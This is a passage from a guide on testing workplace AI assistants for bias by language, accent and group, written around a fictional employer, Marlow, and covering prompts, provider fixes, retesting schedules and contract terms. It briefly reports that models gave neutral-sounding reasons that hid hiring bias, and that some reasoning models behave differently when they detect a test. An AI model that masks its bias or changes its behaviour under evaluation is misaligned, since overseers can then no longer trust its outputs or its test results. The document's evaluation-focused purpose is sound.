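| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.7% | 38.7% |
| Sarvam 105B | 39.8% | 36.0% |

Sarvam 105B comes from India, so a local model is not necessarily fairer. But these gaps don't show which groups a model favoured. DeepSeek and Sarvam seldom favoured the same groups from one question to the next, which suggests that much of their gap is general instability. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps but ranked the groups more consistently, and a small gap that always favours the same groups may do more harm over a career. DeepSeek's gaps came mostly from counter-offers and Sarvam's from starting salaries, so Marlow would have to compare models on its own tasks.

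A human note-taker is expensive, but there is some evidence that one helps. Viewers in the subtitle experiment by Kadoma and colleagues rated speakers higher when they saw accurate, handmade subtitles. A cheaper option is to have someone in Lagos correct the transcript before the assistant summarises it. This delays the summary, and everyone in the meeting has to trust the person making the corrections.

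Barring one use of a tool prevents a particular harm but does not improve the tool. Marlow could switch off transcripts in Lagos until they pass the test, but a deaf engineer there would lose the only practical way to follow a meeting. It is usually better to bar the harmful use, such as citing a summary in a review, and leave the tool on.

### Whether telling a model to be fair works

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, so many administrators will try it first. It usually changes results too little to close a gap, and sometimes it widens the gap.

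In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with the Dutch employment agency UWV and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to approve or reject requests, such as those for loans, visas and job offers, in English and Dutch. Both models tended to favour younger people, women and African Americans when the request stated these characteristics. The best instruction told the models to follow rules on equality, act as an unbiased expert and work through a sequence of steps. It reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27%, so a 10-point gap would fall to about 7. The researchers also had the models summarise the requests and found hardly any bias in the summaries. This fits the view that Marlow should work on its transcripts before its summaries, although both models are now old.

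Nair and colleagues added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to their questions about starting salaries. The salary gap narrowed for most models. Sarvam's fell from 46.8% to 34.9% in English but was still the largest, and GLM 5.1's widened in both languages.

A more serious problem is that an instruction against bias may work in a test but fail in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen job applicants, always with such an instruction. The models showed almost no bias in simple tests. But when the researchers added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models gave neutral-sounding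 reasons, so a manager reading them would not have noticed the bias.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that asking a model to reason step by step also reduces the disadvantage of questions in African American English but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues found that reminders to be unbiased made models worse at recognising differences that matter. Marlow should therefore test any instruction inside the complete assistant, with its usual settings and documents, and include the requests about parental leave in those tests.

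### What only the provider can change

Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the models themselves. They compared a model's internal activity on texts about, say, men and women, and found the direction in which the two differed. While the model worked, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The difference in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. Scores on a general knowledge exam dropped by less than half a percent for some models and by up to 3.7% for others. But an exam might not reveal every side effect. For example, a model that can barely represent gender might confuse maternity leave with paternity leave.

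Providers can also change post-training, the late stage of training that reduced bias in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used post-training to teach two small models to ignore irrelevant facts about the user. They trained each model on 500 pairs of answers. The preferred answer in each pair was correct and stated that the user's background didn't matter. Before this training, one model was 5.5 points more accurate for privileged users than for disadvantaged ones. Afterwards, it was 2.3 points more accurate for disadvantaged users, so the training slightly overcorrected. Its score for following instructions also fell from 59.5% to 55.4%.

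The usual remedy for unequal results across languages and accents is more data. In the WAXAL benchmark of African languages, small models with further training made far fewer errors than the best general-purpose model, but the two kinds of model differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the data contributed. Microsoft's LINGUA Europe and LINGUA Africa programmes build data and models for languages with little digital material, and the company designs some tools with communities in East Africa and South Asia. Its 2026 transparency report gives no figures for how much these programmes improve results.

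Finally, a provider can hold back a feature. Microsoft's Cowork agent refuses to evaluate individual employees, which protects staff even where an employer has no rule of its own. Microsoft also released Copilot Health first to adults in the United States, because its earlier user research had involved the same group. By the same principle, a provider would not offer automatic notes in Recife until somebody had tested them in Portuguese. The Recife staff would have to type their own notes in the meantime, so the provider should commit to a date for the test.

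### Why one test is not enough

A test result applies to one version of a tool, and new models can appear within months. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Customers of a finished product don't usually control when its underlying model changes. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* makes Microsoft responsible for managing the models inside Copilot and customers responsible for ensuring that staff review the output.

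The same model can treat a user differently after a few months because many assistants remember facts from earlier conversations. Fang and colleagues gave 15 models invented user profiles and asked them about other people's emotions, such as how Kevin would feel about an unexpected promotion. The user's background should not affect the answers, but it significantly changed accuracy in 11 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% of the questions correctly with no profile, 80.1% when the user was wealthy and well connected, and 77.4% when the user faced hardship. Adding either profile lowered its accuracy by more than the difference between the two profiles. Six models were significantly more accurate for privileged users, and one was more accurate for disadvantaged users.

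These results come from older models and only 33 questions, but they show why Marlow shouldn't test with new, empty accounts. It could create test accounts with invented histories and make the same requests from each. The histories should reveal identity in several ways, because *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that a name, a direct statement and a chat history each produced different disparities. Old judgements stored in memory can also affect results. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had models score contact-centre calls, past coaching notes changed more answers than any sign of identity did.

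Agents add another difficulty because their errors accumulate across steps. Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 98% of the time for staff in Ohio and 96% of the time for staff in Lagos. If any mistake ruins the task, the agent will succeed 82% of the time in Ohio and 66% in Lagos. A real agent may correct some of its mistakes, so the gap could be smaller.

Research on whether agents widen gaps is at an early stage. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) had models debate one another before making a prediction about a person. In one case, each of three models had an accuracy gap between groups of at most 11.5 points, but their joint prediction had a gap of more than 13 points. Other combinations were fairer than the individual models in them. In a medical study, *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026), placing a model in a workflow that looked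 up information improved most measures of racial bias, but not all. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that little is known about whether to expect more bias or less.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on hiring, lending and medical decisions and found only small effects. In four of the hiring comparisons, names suggesting White men got the lowest scores. But each "agent" made its decision in a single step without using tools, so the study provides little evidence about ten-step tasks.

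Marlow should test whole tasks and record each step. *DUCX* (2026), which studied agents that read chest X-rays, suggests checking whether a tool is less accurate for one group, and whether the agent chooses different steps or expresses more doubt in its explanation for that group. Administrators should also avoid giving an agent a demographic persona, which reduced performance on unrelated tasks by up to 26.2% in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026).

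### A retesting plan for Marlow

Marlow keeps its test set fixed, so any change in the results comes from the tool or from chance. The set contains Marlow's original recordings, the planted remarks, the paired requests and the sentences in local English.

However, a provider might tune its software to a test it has seen, and Marlow's own work will change. So every three months, ten people in each office write five new requests each, and ten new speakers per group record a new script. The provider never receives this fresh set. If results improve on the fixed set but not on the fresh one, the improvement probably won't help staff much.

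Each important request should appear in two or three wordings. When Nair and colleagues rephrased their questions in English, no model ranked the groups in nearly the same order each time. Requests should also look like ordinary work, because Microsoft's researchers found that some reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test.

| Trigger | What Marlow tests |
|---|---|
| The provider changes a model | The fixed set, then the fresh set |
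| An administrator changes instructions or vocabulary | The fixed set for the tasks affected |
| The assistant gains memory | The fixed set, with empty and filled profiles |
| An agent gains a new tool | Whole tasks, with a record of each step |
| A new office, language or type of meeting | New speakers and new requests |
| Several similar complaints | The problem that staff describe |
| Three months without a test | The fresh set |

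A new version goes first to 20 volunteers in each large office for two weeks. The rollout stops if it fails any limit Marlow has already set for transcripts and name swaps. For agents, Marlow runs 200 tasks per office and stops the rollout if success rates differ by more than 10 percentage points. After a stop, staff return to the old version. If the provider no longer offers it, Marlow turns the feature off or bars the uses that could do harm.

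With this many limits, some may fail by chance. If ten independent limits each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Marlow should repeat a failed test on new material before blaming the provider, and keep the rollout paused in the meantime.

It also needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Suppose Marlow runs the same requests through the same version twice, and the average scores typically differ by 1 point. A gap of more than 1 point between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups may still be due to chance, because the highest and lowest of several results tend to be further apart than two results are. Morla and colleagues prove that the gap expected by chance is 1.5 times as large for three groups as for two, and about 2.25 times as large for six. In an earlier draft, they had overlooked this and mistaken a ratio of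 2.4 for a substantial disparity.

### Watching for problems without demographic records

Between tests, Marlow can look for warning signs in information that doesn't identify anyone's ethnicity, gender or disability.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Language settings | Slow replies, refusals or missing features in Portuguese | Accents and dialects of English |
| Edits to drafts | Offices that rewrite much more than others | People who accept poor drafts or have given up |
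| Complaints | Problems nobody thought to test | People who are afraid to complain or blame themselves |
| Sampled review | Wrong facts, changed meanings and an unsuitable tone | Rare errors, and speech errors if no recording exists |

Marlow should compare the share of users who complain in different offices. Suppose that in one month 8 of 640 users complain in the American offices and 3 of 120 in Lagos. The American offices have more complaints, but the rate in Lagos is twice as high. Three complaints are too few to judge the whole Lagos office by, but they are a good reason to call the three people who complained.

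Edits are easy to misread because a writer who is unsure of English may leave a bad sentence alone, and a confident writer may rewrite a good one to suit her taste. Marlow could ask a few people in each office why they made their last five changes.

Local staff could grade a sample of 50 requests and answers from each office every month. If one in five answers is poor, the margin of error is about 11 points, so a single month will reveal only large differences. Collecting these is technically simple with Copilot, since Microsoft stores prompts and responses in each user's mailbox for a period the customer can set. But staff would reasonably object if a reviewer read them without asking. Volunteers could donate their requests instead, although they will probably leave out the embarrassing ones.

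None of these signs would reveal that transcripts are worse for Tamil-speaking women than for other people in Pune. Even without names, data from an office of 25 people, like the one in Rotterdam, raises the privacy problems described earlier. Marlow should use the signs to decide what to test next with a paid panel, and should not treat a month in which they show no problems as proof of equal treatment.

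### Microsoft's steps for deploying other companies' AI

Microsoft's standard has a new chapter on deploying other companies' AI. The chapter is a useful model for Marlow because Microsoft, when it deploys that AI, is in much the same position as its own customers. Its four objectives are to assess the application, deploy it responsibly, detect and respond to problems, and inform users.

To assess an application, a team reads the developer's account of its intended uses, limits and possible misuse. The team checks whether the planned use is sensitive, which requires further review, or restricted, which rules it out. The team may also consider how the tool could change people's roles. It records the plan in an internal register. Marlow should add a line to its own register to record which groups the developer tested.

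Before deployment, the team examines the risks of the tool's actual use, including poor accuracy. Marlow's group tests belong at this stage. The team writes down any remaining risk and the reason for going ahead. The people who oversee the tool get training and the means to override or stop it.

Detection starts with a pilot and a phased release. The team then monitors use and feedback, prepares a plan for incidents and reports problems to the developer. Microsoft gives the example of a customer-service agent on its website. The team compares versions on live traffic, can return to an earlier one, and halts deployment if the agent misses its quality targets. The new chapter doesn't strictly apply because the agent is Microsoft's own product, but the practice is the same.

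Informing users means explaining what the tool is for, where it fails and what safeguards exist. At Marlow, that would include telling the Lagos office the tool's error rate for that office.

Microsoft's description of these steps doesn't require a team to compare results between groups. Its human resources department, for instance, uses Copilot with a knowledge base that covers 120 countries and reports handling 20% more cases, but gives no results by country or language. An employer could follow every step and report the same gain while staff in one country got worse answers than before.

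### What to ask a provider for

Marlow should put these requests in writing before it signs a contract, when it has the most influence.

1. Results for the finished product by language, accent and any other group tested, with sample sizes and margins of error.
2. The name of the model behind each feature, including any smaller model that handles simple requests.
3. Thirty days' notice of a model change, early access for testing, and the option to keep the old version until the tests are complete.
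4. A way to inspect, clear and switch off the assistant's memory, and test accounts whose memories Marlow can edit.
5. A record of each step an agent takes, including the tools it uses.
6. Controls to switch off features by office, add vocabulary and block requests to assess staff.
7. Permission to test the product and share the results with staff.
8. A deadline for correcting a failed limit, and the right to leave the contract if the provider misses it.

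If a provider won't supply results by group, Marlow should ask whether the provider has ever run the test. If results exist but are confidential, the provider could show them to Marlow under a confidentiality agreement or let an outside auditor check whether they meet Marlow's limits. If no results exist, Marlow can ask for a free trial in every office and run its own test, preferably sharing the cost with other customers.

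Until Marlow has results, it should treat the tool as untested for those groups. It should bar any use where an error could damage someone's career, keep a human note-taker for important meetings and sign for one year instead of three. It can also estimate how much working time it might lose. If 120 people in Lagos each spend ten extra minutes a day on corrections, Marlow loses 20 hours of work a day, which is a strong reason to ask for a discount or choose another product.

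However, Marlow should not penalize a provider for publishing its results. A tool with a published 4-point gap may be a better choice than one with no published results, because Marlow can plan around a gap it knows about.
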